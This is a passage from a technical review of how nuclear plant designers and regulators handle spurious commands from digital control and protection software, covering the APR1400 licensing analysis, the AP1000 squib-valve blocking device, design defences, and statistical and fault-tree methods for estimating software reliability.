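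A false display can use up that minute. If the controller also froze the level readings at their normal values, the alarm would never sound. The operators might notice a falling coolant temperature after 150 seconds and stop the pumps after 330, ten seconds too late. The valves are in the same position with or without the false display, so an analysis of the valves alone would not distinguish the two cases.

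Some evidence suggests that this is a practical problem. Cho, Yim and colleagues report that, in validation tests for the APR1400, operators sometimes had difficulty taking manual action in time when a common-cause failure coincided with a design-basis event. They propose a monitoring system that would diagnose such failures in the safety systems and alert the operators. The tests do not provide a response time for spurious feedwater operation, but they are a reason to measure the operators' response in a simulator, with the false display included, instead of assuming three minutes. Any monitoring system that an owner credits also has to be independent of the defect it is meant to reveal.

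### The APR1400 licensing analysis

KEPCO & KHNP carried out an analysis of this kind when they applied for American certification of the APR1400. They considered the non-safety control systems, most of which run on a common digital platform, and acknowledged that software defects could affect them. They divided the control functions into groups, each with at least one controller of its own, and tabulated failures for 17 control groups. Two of the groups control feedwater, and a third starts and stops the feedwater pumps. This kind of division is meant to avoid the arrangement in the worked example, where a single controller operates every valve.

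They postulated four types of failure and set a limit for each.

| Postulated failure | Limit in the safety report |
|---|---|
| One shared signal fails and misleads several control functions | Anticipated operational occurrence |
| A common-cause failure produces several faults in one control group | Anticipated operational occurrence |
| A common-cause failure affects more than one control group | Postulated accident |
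| A common-cause failure produces several wrong commands from the operators' display screens | Postulated accident |

The limits depend mainly on how far the failure reaches. A defect confined to one group has to meet the stricter limits, just as a failed signal does. This is a tougher standard than Scarola later suggested for design defects. The approach is weaker in applying more lenient limits once a defect crosses into a second group, because the case for using them depends on the groups being well separated.

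KEPCO & KHNP did not credit duplicate processors, because a duplicate cannot prevent the effects of an erroneous signal. They did not credit diagnostics or alarms either. For the first two failure types, they credited the division into groups and the features that protect the controllers from a flood of network messages. They also credited a separate group that must give permission before the turbine bypass valves, which send steam past the turbine, can open. They did not list that permission as credited for failures of several groups, where the same defect might affect both the main bypass controller and the group that checks it.

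For most failures, the analysts compared the effects qualitatively with events in the safety report and calculated a new transient only where they thought it necessary. For failures of more than one group, they simulated two events with RELAP5, a program that calculates the flow of water, steam and heat through a reactor. The simulations started from nominal plant conditions, which American practice allows for events beyond the design basis.

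For the first of the two events, they plotted core power, pressure, emergency injection flow, and the margin before boiling covers the fuel with an insulating film of steam, which suggests that the event threatens the fuel as pressure falls. For the second, they plotted the pressure at the outlet of the coolant pumps and the flow through the relief valves, so they were probably testing the highest pressure in the cooling circuit. They assessed false commands from the display screens against similar concerns, the integrity of the fuel cladding and of the primary system.

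Seventeen groups can form 136 pairs and more than 131,000 combinations of two or more. Two simulations can cover them only if the chosen events are the worst for every limit, so the argument for that choice matters more than the accuracy of the simulations. KEPCO & KHNP concluded that none of the postulated failures would cause conditions that exceed the acceptance criteria. The public version omits the detailed assumptions, the reasons for choosing the two events, and the calculated results as proprietary. Outside engineers can therefore follow the structure of the argument but cannot check how close either event came to its limit.

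NRC staff also had trouble telling whether one failure affected a whole group or a single component, because the analysis did not clearly list the pumps and valves that each group controlled. KEPCO/KHNP's *Supplemental Response to Request for Additional Information* reproduces the staff's questions from January 2016. The applicants pointed to the tables that identified the equipment and agreed to clarify them.

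Another question concerned the comparisons with existing events. The applicants had written that the loss of condenser vacuum bounded the failure in which a reactor power signal falsely reads low, apparently without explaining why. Losing the vacuum deprives the turbine of its normal outlet for steam, so the plant suddenly has trouble removing heat. A false power signal is a very different cause, but the comparison could still be valid if both events make the reactor produce more heat than the plant removes and the loss of vacuum creates the larger mismatch. The applicants had to demonstrate this. KEPCO/KHNP replied with a table giving a basis for each comparison, which the public version again leaves out.

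The staff also asked why the analysis seemed to consider only shared signals as a cause of common failure, and not others such as electromagnetic interference or earthquakes. They accepted that the four failure types might cover those causes, but noted that the applicants had neither claimed nor argued this. The cause matters if it can disturb several groups at once, as an earthquake could, because it then affects which equipment fails together and which limit applies. Otherwise, a bounding argument does not depend on the cause of a wrong command. The applicants agreed to add assumptions about earthquakes and interference.

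The applicants had issued a second revision by January 2018, according to NRC records. That September, the NRC published its conclusions on the whole design in the *Advanced Power Reactor 1400 (APR1400) Final Safety Evaluation Report* (2018), which includes a 397-page chapter on instrumentation and control. The staff's questions had already led the applicants to change the 2014 version, and the completed review does not mean that the staff accepted every comparison in it.

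## Design features that limit what software can command

If an analysis shows that an unwanted action would exceed its limit, the designer can change the equipment so that software cannot cause it. Westinghouse had to do this for the AP1000, a pressurised water reactor that can cool itself in an emergency without pumps. The company reviewed the false commands its protection system might send and found that existing accident analyses bounded nearly all of them, according to ONR's *GDA close-out for the AP1000 reactor GI-AP1000-CI-04 PMS Spurious Operation Blockers* (2017). The main exceptions were commands to open valves that are operated by an explosive charge. Westinghouse proposed a separate device to block these commands.

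A blocking device is one of several features that restrict what a controller can command. These features stop different kinds of wrong command, and any of them can fail.

### Segmentation

In a segmented design, each group of equipment has its own controller, which receives only the signals that the group needs. A fault in one controller can still operate everything in its group, but not equipment in other groups. Segmentation fails if the controllers share a network or power supply that can disrupt them all, or if they run the same program and encounter the same triggering condition. Many digital upgrades instead combine separate functions in one device. NEI's *Guidance for Addressing Software Common Cause Failure* (2021) warns that a single defect can then make all of those functions fail together.

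The benefit of dividing equipment among controllers depends on how the designer divides it. In the feedwater example, one controller could open four valves and remove 147 megawatts of extra heat from the reactor. Two controllers with two valves each would not reduce that figure, because two open valves already take all the spare water the pumps can deliver. Four controllers with one valve each would halve the figure.

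Some functions have to exchange signals. For example, feedwater control may need a signal that the reactor has tripped. A single on/off wire can carry that signal and little else, whereas a network connection could also carry a flood of faulty messages.

### Priority logic and interlocks

Priority logic receives commands for one valve from several sources, such as a controller, a protection system and an operator's switch, and passes on one of them by a fixed rule. It stops wrong commands from lower-ranked sources but not from the highest-ranked one. Designers keep it simple enough to test completely. Three sources that can each command open, shut or nothing produce only 27 combinations. But every command passes through the priority logic, so a failure there can block or corrupt all of them.

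If the protection system always has priority over its backup, a defect that makes the protection system hold a valve shut can prevent the backup from opening it. Designers can instead rank commands by their effect, so that "open" always takes priority if open is the safe position. But then a false open command from any source also takes priority, and this rule helps little with a relief valve, which has more than one safe position.

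An interlock blocks a command unless some measured condition holds, and a permissive is the signal that the condition has been met. For example, the *AP1000 Design Control Document* describes an interlock that prevents operators from starting the last stage of depressurisation by hand until pressure has fallen below a setpoint or the system has already signalled the first three stages to open. Operators also have to use two controls at once.

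Interlocks stop commands that come at the wrong time. If the interlock is part of the program that issues the command, however, one defect can affect both. A hardwired interlock built from relays avoids this problem. It can still fail by sticking in the blocked state or, if it shares a sensor with the controller instead of having its own, by acting on a false signal from that sensor.

### Limits on travel and speed

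A mechanical stop prevents a valve from opening past a certain point, whatever command it receives. If each feedwater valve in the example had a stop that limited its flow to 600 kg per second instead of 750, a fully open valve would add 100 kg of extra water per second, and water would enter the steam pipes after 400 seconds instead of 160. Operators who needed three minutes after the alarm would stop the pumps after 280 seconds, two minutes before water entered the pipes. Without the stop, they would be too late if one or two valves opened.

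The disadvantage is that the plant can never have the extra flow, even when it needs to refill a steam generator quickly. A stop can also work loose, or someone can fit a larger valve without recalculating the flow. A maximum opening stored as a software setting is much weaker protection, because wrong settings and configurations caused many of the software failures in the American event reports.

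Limiting an actuator's speed gives operators and protection systems more time to respond, but it can also make the outcome worse. In the earlier example, a slower rod withdrawal did not set off the fast trip. A designer who slows the rods therefore has to check that the trips still respond in time. Aircraft designers face similar choices when they limit an autopilot's authority over the control surfaces.

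### Watchdog timers

A watchdog timer limits how long a hung controller can hold an old command, because it acts once the program's regular pulse has stopped for a set time. If the old command lets 250 kg per second too much through a valve, a two-second timeout limits the excess to about 500 kg, plus whatever flows while the valve moves.

The timer does not detect a program that keeps running but calculates the wrong answer, such as the one with the faulty density table. It can also miss a hang if the pulse comes from a part of the program that is still working. To reduce that risk, designers can give the timer its own clock and have the program send the pulse only after it has finished the whole control calculation. Some timers also react to pulses that arrive too early, because an early pulse may mean the program skipped part of its work.

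A network overload could stop the watchdog pulse in many controllers at once. The watchdogs would then move all the affected equipment to its preset positions. Engineers need to include that combination of movements in the list of unwanted actions, even though no program commanded it.

### Diverse actuation systems

A diverse actuation system monitors the plant separately and starts emergency equipment if the main protection system has not. It cannot cancel a false command from the main system, and it can issue false commands of its own. Designers can reduce the risk of it issuing false commands by setting its trip points further from normal operation, but it then responds later in a real accident.

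The technology of the AP1000's diverse system varies by country. The version that ONR assessed for Britain uses discrete electronics. Westinghouse built the system for the Sanmen and Haiyang plants in China from programmable logic chips, according to *Development, Application and Licensing of FPGA Based Safety Systems*, by Tuite and Carvajal, who both work for Westinghouse. The NRC and ONR both count such logic as software, though Tuite and Carvajal consider the chips simpler than processors and may be right.

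### The conflict in every blocking feature

Any device that can block a false command can also block a genuine one. Suppose false commands arrive f times a year and genuine demands d times a year. Let u be the probability that the device lets a false command through, and b the probability that it blocks a genuine one. If an unwanted action does harm H₁ and a missing action does harm H₂, the device reduces total harm only if

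f × (1 − u) × H₁ > d × b × H₂.

Suppose a false command to open a valve arrives once in 1,000 years and a genuine one once in 100 years, and that failing to open is 100 times as harmful as opening needlessly. Even if a blocking device stops every false command, it reduces expected harm only if it blocks fewer than one genuine command in 1,000.

Westinghouse's *Response to Request For Additional Information (RAI)* cites a risk achievement worth of about 44 for the failure of certain combinations of three of the AP1000's depressurisation valves to open. The estimated risk would therefore be about 44 times higher if that failure were certain. A block that added a 1-in-1,000 chance of this failure would raise the estimated risk by about 4%.

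Voting also affects this balance, because requiring two signals out of four instead of one makes unwanted action less likely but failure to act more likely. The AP1000's protection system uses two-of-four voting for many of its start signals, and each division carries out the vote twice. Voting works well against a failed sensor or circuit card, but not against a software defect that all four divisions share.

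Designers can also choose how equipment responds when power fails. Energise-to-actuate equipment needs power to act, so a power failure leaves it idle. This suits a valve that must not open needlessly, but the valve needs a reliable supply, such as batteries, to open in an accident. De-energise-to-actuate equipment acts when it loses power, as control rods do when they drop into a reactor. Neither choice protects against a program that sends a false command while the power is on.

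### The AP1000 blocking device

If the AP1000 loses coolant, its automatic depressurisation system lowers the pressure in the reactor so that water can drain in by gravity from a large tank inside the containment building. The first three of the system's four stages use motor-operated valves. The fourth uses squib valves, which open when an explosive charge fires. Operators cannot close them again. Squib valves also open the lines from the tank to the reactor.

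Opening these valves by mistake during normal operation could cause a large loss of coolant. ONR's *PMS Spurious Operation* found that opening another set, the containment recirculation valves, could drain the tank and disable both of the main systems that cool the reactor after a trip, if operators did not isolate the valves. The forces on the pipes are also much greater if a squib valve opens during normal operation. NRC inspectors noted an initial pressure of 2,250 psi for that case, compared with 600 psi for the case in the risk assessment. They also raised concerns about how Westinghouse was using the calculated loads.

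Westinghouse estimated that the protection system in the British design would actuate spuriously about once in 1,000 years. ONR generally requires a design-basis analysis for faults more frequent than once in 100,000 years. ONR also assumes that if a software fault in a protection system causes an accident, that system cannot help to stop it. In the United States, Westinghouse claimed better reliability for the system, so the same event fell outside the design basis.

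The American design included a block for the depressurisation valves when the NRC certified it, but without details. Southern Nuclear, which operates the two AP1000s at Vogtle, supplied those details in October 2016 and asked to add a block for the tank's injection valves. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of New Reactors* explains how the device works and why the staff accepted it.

Each of the four protection divisions has its own device, which is made from commercial relays, alarm modules and a current converter and runs no software. By default, the device sends a blocking signal to the highest-priority input of the module that commands each valve, so the block overrides an open command from the protection computers. Any one of four signals removes the block.

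| Signal that removes the block | Reason |
|---|---|
| Low level in either core makeup tank | These tanks supply the first emergency water. At normal pressure they stay full even if their outlet valves open by mistake, so a falling level points to a real loss of coolant. |
| Low voltage at a battery charger | After 22 hours without outside power, the protection system opens the depressurisation valves. |
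| Switch in the control room | Operators may need to open the valves by hand, and one or both makeup tanks may be out of service during shutdown. |
| Transfer of control to the remote shutdown room | Operators may have had to leave the control room. |

The device removes the block at a higher tank level than the level that starts depressurisation, so in a real accident the valves are free to open before the command arrives. A latch then keeps the block off even if the level signal recovers. Power failure also removes the block, but it should not open the valves because the protection computers need power to command them.

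The device shares level sensors with the protection system. The NRC staff accepted this partly because other divisions measure the same tanks, which would expose a false reading, and partly because a low level signal does not open the valves without other signals. The shared sensors are a weakness, but a software defect cannot remove the block unless it also changes the sensor signals.

The staff initially questioned whether the injection valves needed a block. Each line has a check valve that stops reactor coolant from flowing backwards into the tank, so the staff did not see how a false opening could cause a loss of coolant. They also worried that a more complex circuit might prevent the valves from opening when needed. Southern Nuclear replied that full reactor pressure would slightly deform the check valves, though they would still work, and that each has a 1/8-inch hole that would let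 coolant escape. The staff accepted this explanation.

The explanation is adequate, but the benefit looks modest. A simple flow calculation gives a leak of roughly 1 kg per second through such a hole, far less than through an open fourth-stage valve. The staff judged, without a calculation, that the changes would reduce total risk by a very small amount. The existing risk assessment treated the blocked commands as part of a broader event, so it could not show how much the device helped.

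The staff also considered what would happen if a block failed to lift, and found that a failed output contact would affect only one valve. The first three stages and the injection lines have parallel paths, and two divisions can unblock each fourth-stage valve. Vogtle's technical specifications also cover manual controls in the diverse actuation system for the fourth-stage, injection and recirculation valves, as listed in *Evaluation of the Proposed Change*.

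The operating rules give priority to letting the valves operate when needed. If a device's unblocking function fails, operators must remove its block within eight hours or declare the affected valves inoperable. They keep the block off during much of shutdown, when the makeup tanks may be unavailable. Every 12 hours staff compare the level readings, every 92 days they test that the block lifts, and every two years they test the logic and manual switches.

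Britain required more of the device because, as ONR pointed out, the blocking signal in the American version has to pass through the priority module, so a fault there could defeat the block. Westinghouse therefore proposed a simpler interface that stops open commands before they reach the valves, and extended the block to the recirculation valves. It calculated that, with the block included, the protection system would cause spurious opening less than once in 10 million years and would still fail on no more than one genuine demand in 1,000.

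ONR accepted this in March 2017 but left a future owner to complete the detailed design and confirm the reliability figures. Those figures depend heavily on how the owner operates the device. If the protection system sends a false command once in 1,000 years, the block can let through no more than 0.01% of such commands. Removing the block for eight hours a year would expose the valves for about 0.09% of the time, nine times that limit. An owner would have to include such periods in the calculation.

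Besides the frequency claim, Westinghouse gave ONR a review by an expert panel, which concluded that other accidents in the design basis bounded spurious opening of the fourth-stage and injection valves. This gave ONR further confidence. Westinghouse therefore had both a bounding argument and a physical block for the commands that its first review had failed to bound.

### Evidence on diversity

The AP1000 device and the computers it checks are unlikely to share a design defect because they use different technology. Engineers have also tried to protect against shared defects by having separate teams write different programs for the same task. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

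Knight and Leveson gave students at two American universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately and produced 27 programs, each of which had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million further tests and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

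Six of the programs made no errors, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on only about 130 tests. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

By their counts, an average program failed on about 700 tests in a million. A majority vote among three programs chosen at random would have been wrong on about 37, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about one, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the group's failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

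The students were less experienced than reactor software developers, and random tests differ from plant conditions, so these ratios do not carry over to a nuclear plant. The experiment also counted any wrong answer, not just false commands to act. Still, it shows that independently written programs can fail on the same difficult inputs. All 27 students worked from the same specification, and the comparison might have missed an error in it because the reference program could have contained the same error.

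The NRC is similarly cautious about numerical scores for diversity. Its reviewers can consult a published method that measures how different two systems are, but the agency warns that nobody has benchmarked the method and that applicants should not rely on it alone.

### Defensive measures and the NEI proposals

Diversity has limits, and it also adds expense because the plant has to maintain a second design and train people to use it. In EPRI's *Protecting Against Digital Common-Cause Failure* (2010), engineers from EPRI and the French utility EDF argued that regulators and designers relied too much on diversity. The engineers recommended combining it with defensive measures, which are design features that prevent defects or the conditions that trigger them.

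For example, a program can repeat the same steps at fixed intervals whatever the plant is doing, and send the same number of messages during an accident as in normal operation. An accident then puts no unusual load on the computer or network. A program that never uses the calendar date cannot fail because of a particular date. These measures reduce the number of conditions that could trigger a failure, without adding a second system.

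EPRI distinguished four routes to a common-cause failure, which call for different defences.

| Route | Example | Useful defence |
|---|---|---|
| One shared digital component | A single processor commands several valves | Separate controllers |
| The same or similar faults in several units | One program in four divisions | Different systems, or different operating conditions |
| A failure that spreads between units | Bad messages from one controller stop another | Restricted communication |
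| A condition that stresses every unit | A surge of alarms overloads all the processors | Constant workload and spare capacity |

The examples in the table are illustrative. Divisions that run identical software can still operate under different conditions. If engineers start four identical divisions on different days, a counter that overflows after 100 days will not overflow in all of them at once. Staggered starts do not protect against the faulty density table, because all four divisions measure the same water. EPRI also cautioned that diversity has limited value against errors in requirements.

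NEI tried to turn this approach into a method for licensing. Its 2021 draft, NEI 20-07, set out design objectives for protection software, drawn mainly from the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. An owner who showed that the software met these objectives could stop treating it as a source of common-cause failure. In support, NEI cited an EPRI review that found no common-cause software failure in more than 1.6 billion hours of operation of digital platforms certified to IEC 61508.

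That record supports careful development, but it concerns platforms, the basic hardware and software on which owners build their own applications. NEI extrapolated it to the applications, where an owner can still specify the wrong logic or enter the wrong setpoint. The total may also be the sum of each device's hours. If four devices make up one protection system, 1.6 billion device-hours amount to only 400 million hours in which a complete system could have failed.

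NEI's *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2023) instead uses three later EPRI methods. Engineers document the design with the Digital Engineering Guide. They then use HAZCADS, a hazard-analysis method, to look for control actions that would be unsafe in some plant condition and to set a target for reducing the risk from each. They use DRAM, a reliability method, to work out what could cause each unsafe action and to choose measures to prevent or limit it. The owner combines the results into a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each claim.

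This method suits spurious operation better than the 2021 draft does, because an unsafe control action can be an unneeded command. But NEI still defines a digital common-cause failure as a loss of function, and it limits the method to the most important safety systems. An engineer who follows the definition could overlook valves that open by mistake, and the method's limited scope could leave the feedwater controller unexamined.

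In *Addressing Hazards from Common Causes in Engineering Digital I&C Systems*, Birla (2023), who works in the NRC's research office, also favours preventing hazards during development. The paper places diverse equipment among the measures that react to a fault during operation, which cost more. Preventing the defect is cheaper if it works, but the AP1000 block can protect against a defect that the developers missed.

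## Arguing that the failure is too unlikely to analyse

An owner who can show that a defect is absent, or will almost never be triggered, doesn't need a blocking device or a calculation of how the plant would respond. Owners make this case by testing the digital device completely, by judging from its design and history that failure is unlikely, or by calculating that the failure adds little to the risk of core damage.

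### Testing every case

Under BTP 7-19, NRC reviewers accept testing as grounds for dismissing a common-cause failure only if the testing is exhaustive. The applicant must test every combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the logic and every transition between operating modes, and compare each output with a predetermined result. Tests of analogue inputs must cover their whole range and values just outside it. The results must also account for spurious operation, so the device must not operate when it should not. The applicant may leave out unused inputs if the system can force them to a safe state.

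A device with 32 on/off inputs has 2³² combinations, about 4.3 billion. Trying them all at 1,000 tests a second would take about 50 days, which is slow but feasible. Trying every pair of successive combinations at that rate would take 585 million years. A 12-bit converter on an analogue input reports one of 4,096 values, so ten such inputs have 2¹²⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁶. Testing them all would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ years even at a billion tests a second, so an ordinary feedwater controller could never meet the criterion.

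No device with memory could meet it literally either, because a sequence of inputs can be any length. Engineers can instead test states. If a device has n bits of input and m bits of memory, its next step depends only on those n + m bits, so 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ tests cover every possible sequence. A device with eight input bits and four bits of memory needs only 4,096 tests. But one kilobyte of memory has far too many states to test, a number with nearly 2,500 digits. The tester must also be able to put the device into each state and know that it has no other memory. Otherwise the tests would miss, for example, a forgotten counter that overflows after 100 days.

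Exhaustive testing also requires knowing the correct output for every test. For 4.3 billion tests, that means writing another program to calculate the outputs, and if its programmer takes the water densities from the same faulty table, every test passes despite the error. Exhaustive testing can show that a device meets its specification, but not that the specification is right. The NRC expects the design process and hazard analysis to catch many errors in the specification.

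NEI made a weaker version of the argument in a 2020 draft. If the plant only encounters conditions that the software has already handled in testing or service, and engineers have corrected every defect they found there, it will never trigger the remaining defects. This is true, but a controller with 10³⁶ possible inputs rarely receives exactly the same input twice. The argument therefore has to assume that the software responds similarly to nearby inputs. That assumption fails at 150 °C in the density table, a boundary that the tester may not know about.

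Exhaustive testing is therefore practical mainly for small devices, such as the priority logic with 27 combinations of commands. This makes it more useful for proving a blocking device than for proving the controller it blocks.

### The meaning of "sufficiently low"

For less important equipment, owners can argue from judgement. NRC (2018), in Supplement 1 to Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-22, explains how to write a qualitative assessment of a digital change made under 10 CFR 50.59. The assessment weighs three factors:

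- **Design attributes** include watchdogs that work independently of the software, segmentation, self-testing, simplicity, and triggers that cannot reach every copy at once.
- **Quality of the design process** covers the standards that the developers followed and their testing and control of changes.
- **Operating experience** counts if the equipment ran with a substantially similar architecture, in similar conditions and modes of operation.

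The owner can offset a weakness in one factor with a strength in another. For example, a simple, thoroughly tested device may need little operating history. The NRC considers the first two factors essential in every assessment, but it allows operating experience to compensate for weaknesses in them. Custom and user-configurable software is harder to support with experience, because few other plants run the same thing.

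The owner tries to show that the likelihood of failure is "sufficiently low". The NRC, following an industry guide, defines this as much lower than the likelihood of failures that the safety report considers, such as single failures, and comparable to that of common-cause failures that the report does not consider, such as design flaws and errors in maintenance or calibration. If the owner reaches this conclusion, the 10 CFR 50.59 evaluation does not have to cover the failure's effects.

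The definition contains no number, and its second half is awkward because it compares the new software with design flaws and calibration errors. The likelihood of those flaws and errors is poorly known, and they caused many of the digital failures in the American event reports. Two careful engineers could read the same file and disagree, and neither could show the other to be wrong. The NRC asks owners to document their reasoning well enough for an independent reader to verify it, partly because its inspectors had found inconsistencies in earlier evaluations. This helps reviewers follow the judgement without making it easier to test.

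The supplement applies mainly to safety-related equipment of modest importance. Its examples include digital relays, breakers with embedded digital devices, recorders, and controls for chillers and for the systems that support emergency diesel generators. It is not aimed at replacing the reactor protection system or the system that starts emergency equipment, although the NRC's 2026 draft would reword that exclusion.

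Owners may also use the method for non-safety control systems, which include most feedwater controllers. The NRC expects the evaluation to be straightforward if the change neither connects separate channels or systems nor reduces their independence. It wants a more careful review when a change combines functions in one controller. An owner who replaced four feedwater controllers with one, as in the earlier example, might need prior approval. The change could reduce the separation described in the safety report, and such a reduction counts as more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of a malfunction.

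The NRC also lets owners count features outside the digital equipment, such as mechanical stops on valves and limiters on pump speed. These features limit the effect of a wrong command, not its likelihood, so an assessment that relies on them is partly a bounding argument. Before accepting a qualitative assessment under BTP 7-19, NRC reviewers also look for a hazard analysis showing how hazardous effects, including spurious operations, are bounded or taken into account. The judgement about likelihood therefore does not fully replace the study of consequences.

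### How much a clean record proves

Statistics can replace some of the judgement. Suppose a program fails on any one demand with probability p, and engineers test it on n independent demands drawn from the same mix of conditions that it will meet in the plant. The chance that it passes them all is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. To be 99% confident that the failure probability is below p, the engineers need enough tests that a program with that failure probability would pass them all no more than 1% of the time:

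e⁻ⁿᵖ ≤ 0.01, so n ≥ ln(100)/p ≈ 4.6/p.

The same reasoning works for spurious operation, with running time in place of demands.

| Claim, at 99% confidence | Failure-free record needed |
|---|---|
| Fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
| Fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| Fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 demands | 460,000 demands |
| Operates spuriously less than once in 100 years | 460 years |
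| Operates spuriously less than once in 1,000 years | 4,600 years |

If each test takes ten minutes on a simulator, 46,000 tests take about 320 days on one machine or a month on ten. A claim of 1 in 10,000 is therefore feasible, and British inspectors use the same figure as their limit for a single computer-based system. Supporting a claim of 1 in 100,000 would take ten times as long. If one test fails, the engineers would need about 66,000 tests in total to support the original claim for that program. In practice they correct the defect, and because this changes the program, they have to start the count again.

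The tests also have to be representative, since demands drawn only from full-power operation would never expose the faulty density table. Representative tests for spurious operation are harder to design, because they must cover the long, varied periods when the system should not act, including start-ups, maintenance and failing sensors.

Running many copies shortens the time needed to gather operating experience only if the copies operate under different conditions. A hundred controllers at a hundred plants accumulate 4,600 years of experience in 46 years, but four divisions monitoring one reactor provide hardly more evidence about a shared defect than one division.

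With no common-cause failure in the 1.6 billion hours cited by NEI, the formula also gives a 99% limit of about one failure in 40,000 years of operation, or one in 10,000 years if the devices work in groups of four. Both figures assume that the platforms share one failure rate and that someone would have noticed and reported a failure.

### Two papers from 1993 and the replies

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined how much confidence in future reliability a period of failure-free operation can justify. If an observer starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible and then sees t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. Littlewood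 and Strigini also considered evidence from the development process, earlier products and diverse versions, but did not find it strong enough to support the extreme reliability that some industries wanted.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Civil aviation aimed for catastrophic failure rates of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the formula above, demonstrating that rate by testing would take 4.6 billion hours, or 525,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would still take 525 years. Butler and Finelli argued that combining several different programs does not help. Engineers can calculate a very low failure rate for the combination only if they assume that the programs fail independently, and checking that assumption takes as much testing as checking the whole system.

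Both papers are mainly about extreme claims, and requiring a protection system to work on 9,999 demands in 10,000 is less extreme than those. Claims about spurious operation come closer. A rate of once in 1,000 years is about 10⁻⁷ per hour, so testing alone could not support Westinghouse's estimate for the AP1000 protection system.

The main reply is that engineers always know something about the program before they test it. They may have read the code, proved some of its properties mathematically, or kept the design so simple that it could be free of defects. Suppose this evidence gives them a confidence θ that the program has no defects. To be cautious, they assume that any defective program fails just over once in 10,000 demands, which makes it as hard as possible for testing to expose. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate how many failure-free tests they need to be 99% sure that the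 program fails less often than that.

| Confidence beforehand that there is no defect | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 68,000 |
| 50% | 46,000 |
| 90% | 24,000 |
| 98% | 7,000 |
| 99% | none |

Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues developed this kind of worst-case reasoning in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). It answers part of the 1993 argument, because a program that may be perfect has a chance of at least θ of never failing, however long it runs. But the table shows that the result depends heavily on the starting belief. Being 90% sure in advance only halves the testing required, and someone who starts out 99% sure has already assumed what the testing was meant to show.

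Littlewood and John Rushby made better use of the idea in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012). If a complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that a simple second channel is imperfect, both fail together on no more than 1 in 100,000 demands. This holds even if an imperfect second channel fails every time the complex one does, so their failures need not be independent. The argument suits a small device that engineers can test exhaustively. It is of little use for two large programs, since neither is likely to be perfect.

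### Putting unsafe commands into a fault tree

When testing cannot supply a probability, analysts have to estimate it another way. Idaho National Laboratory (INL) has developed methods that start from a list of unsafe commands, place them in a model of the plant and estimate how likely each command is.

The list comes from systems-theoretic process analysis, which treats an accident as a problem of control instead of a chain of broken parts. The analyst draws each controller, the commands it sends and the feedback it receives, and asks how each command could be unsafe. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, give four categories. For a feedwater valve, the controller might:

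1. fail to open the valve when the plant needs water;
2. open it when the plant does not;
3. open it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
4. hold it open too long or close it too soon.

Only the first is purely a failure to act. The other three cover most forms of spurious operation, including the right action at the wrong time, which lists of component failures tend to omit.

A fault tree starts from one unwanted outcome, the top event, and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. INL's analysts first build a tree for the hardware. They then draw the control structure in layers, from divisions down to racks and single processors, and add the unsafe commands that could lead to the top event. For example, they include a missing command in a tree for failure to trip but not in one for spurious actuation. Next they add common-cause failures for each group of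 identical components. Finally they look for the smallest combinations of failures that produce the top event, especially any single failure that can cause it alone, and for ways to remove that failure's causes.

The layers make the common-cause failures easier to see. INL's example of a reactor trip system has four divisions, each with two racks of two logic processors. A shared defect can affect all 16 processors, the four in one division, or the two in one rack. The analysts do not consider a defect that affects only two or three divisions. This simplification matters more for spurious operation than for failure to act, because two false signals are enough to cause a trip under two-of-four voting.

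When test data are scarce, INL uses a method called BAHAMAS to estimate how often software fails. It assumes that software failures come from human mistakes during development, and it estimates how likely those mistakes are with techniques first designed for operators. This gives a probability that the program contains faults, which the analysts multiply by the ratio of failures to faults in similar existing software. They therefore treat a program that is twice as likely to contain faults as twice as likely to fail.

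That proportion is convenient but doubtful. How often a defect causes failure depends on how often its triggering condition occurs in the plant, which the quality of the development process does not determine. One defect triggered by a common condition can cause more failures than ten triggered by conditions that never arise.

### The INL case study

*Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applied these methods to a four-division trip system and a matching system for starting emergency equipment, both modelled on the APR1400. The trip system contains bistable processors, which compare measurements with their setpoints, and logic processors, which count the votes.

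| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Software failure of one processor | 1.87 × 10⁻⁴ | BAHAMAS, from estimated human error |
| Share of that failure common to all eight bistable processors | 0.429 | Analysts' scores |
| Share common to the two bistable processors in one division | 0.568 | Analysts' scores |
| Share common to all 16 logic processors | 0.568 | Calculated from the published probabilities |
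| Hardware failure of one bistable processor | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | An earlier Korean reliability study |

The shares are called beta factors. Analysts grade the system from A (worst) to E (best) on eight subjects, including separation, testing and safety culture, and add up the weights assigned to those grades. Reliability engineers had designed the scheme for hardware. Bao and colleagues changed the weights to emphasise software and widened the range so that almost all of a program's failures could be common-cause failures. Such a high share is reasonable for identical programs, but the new weights are also a matter of judgement.

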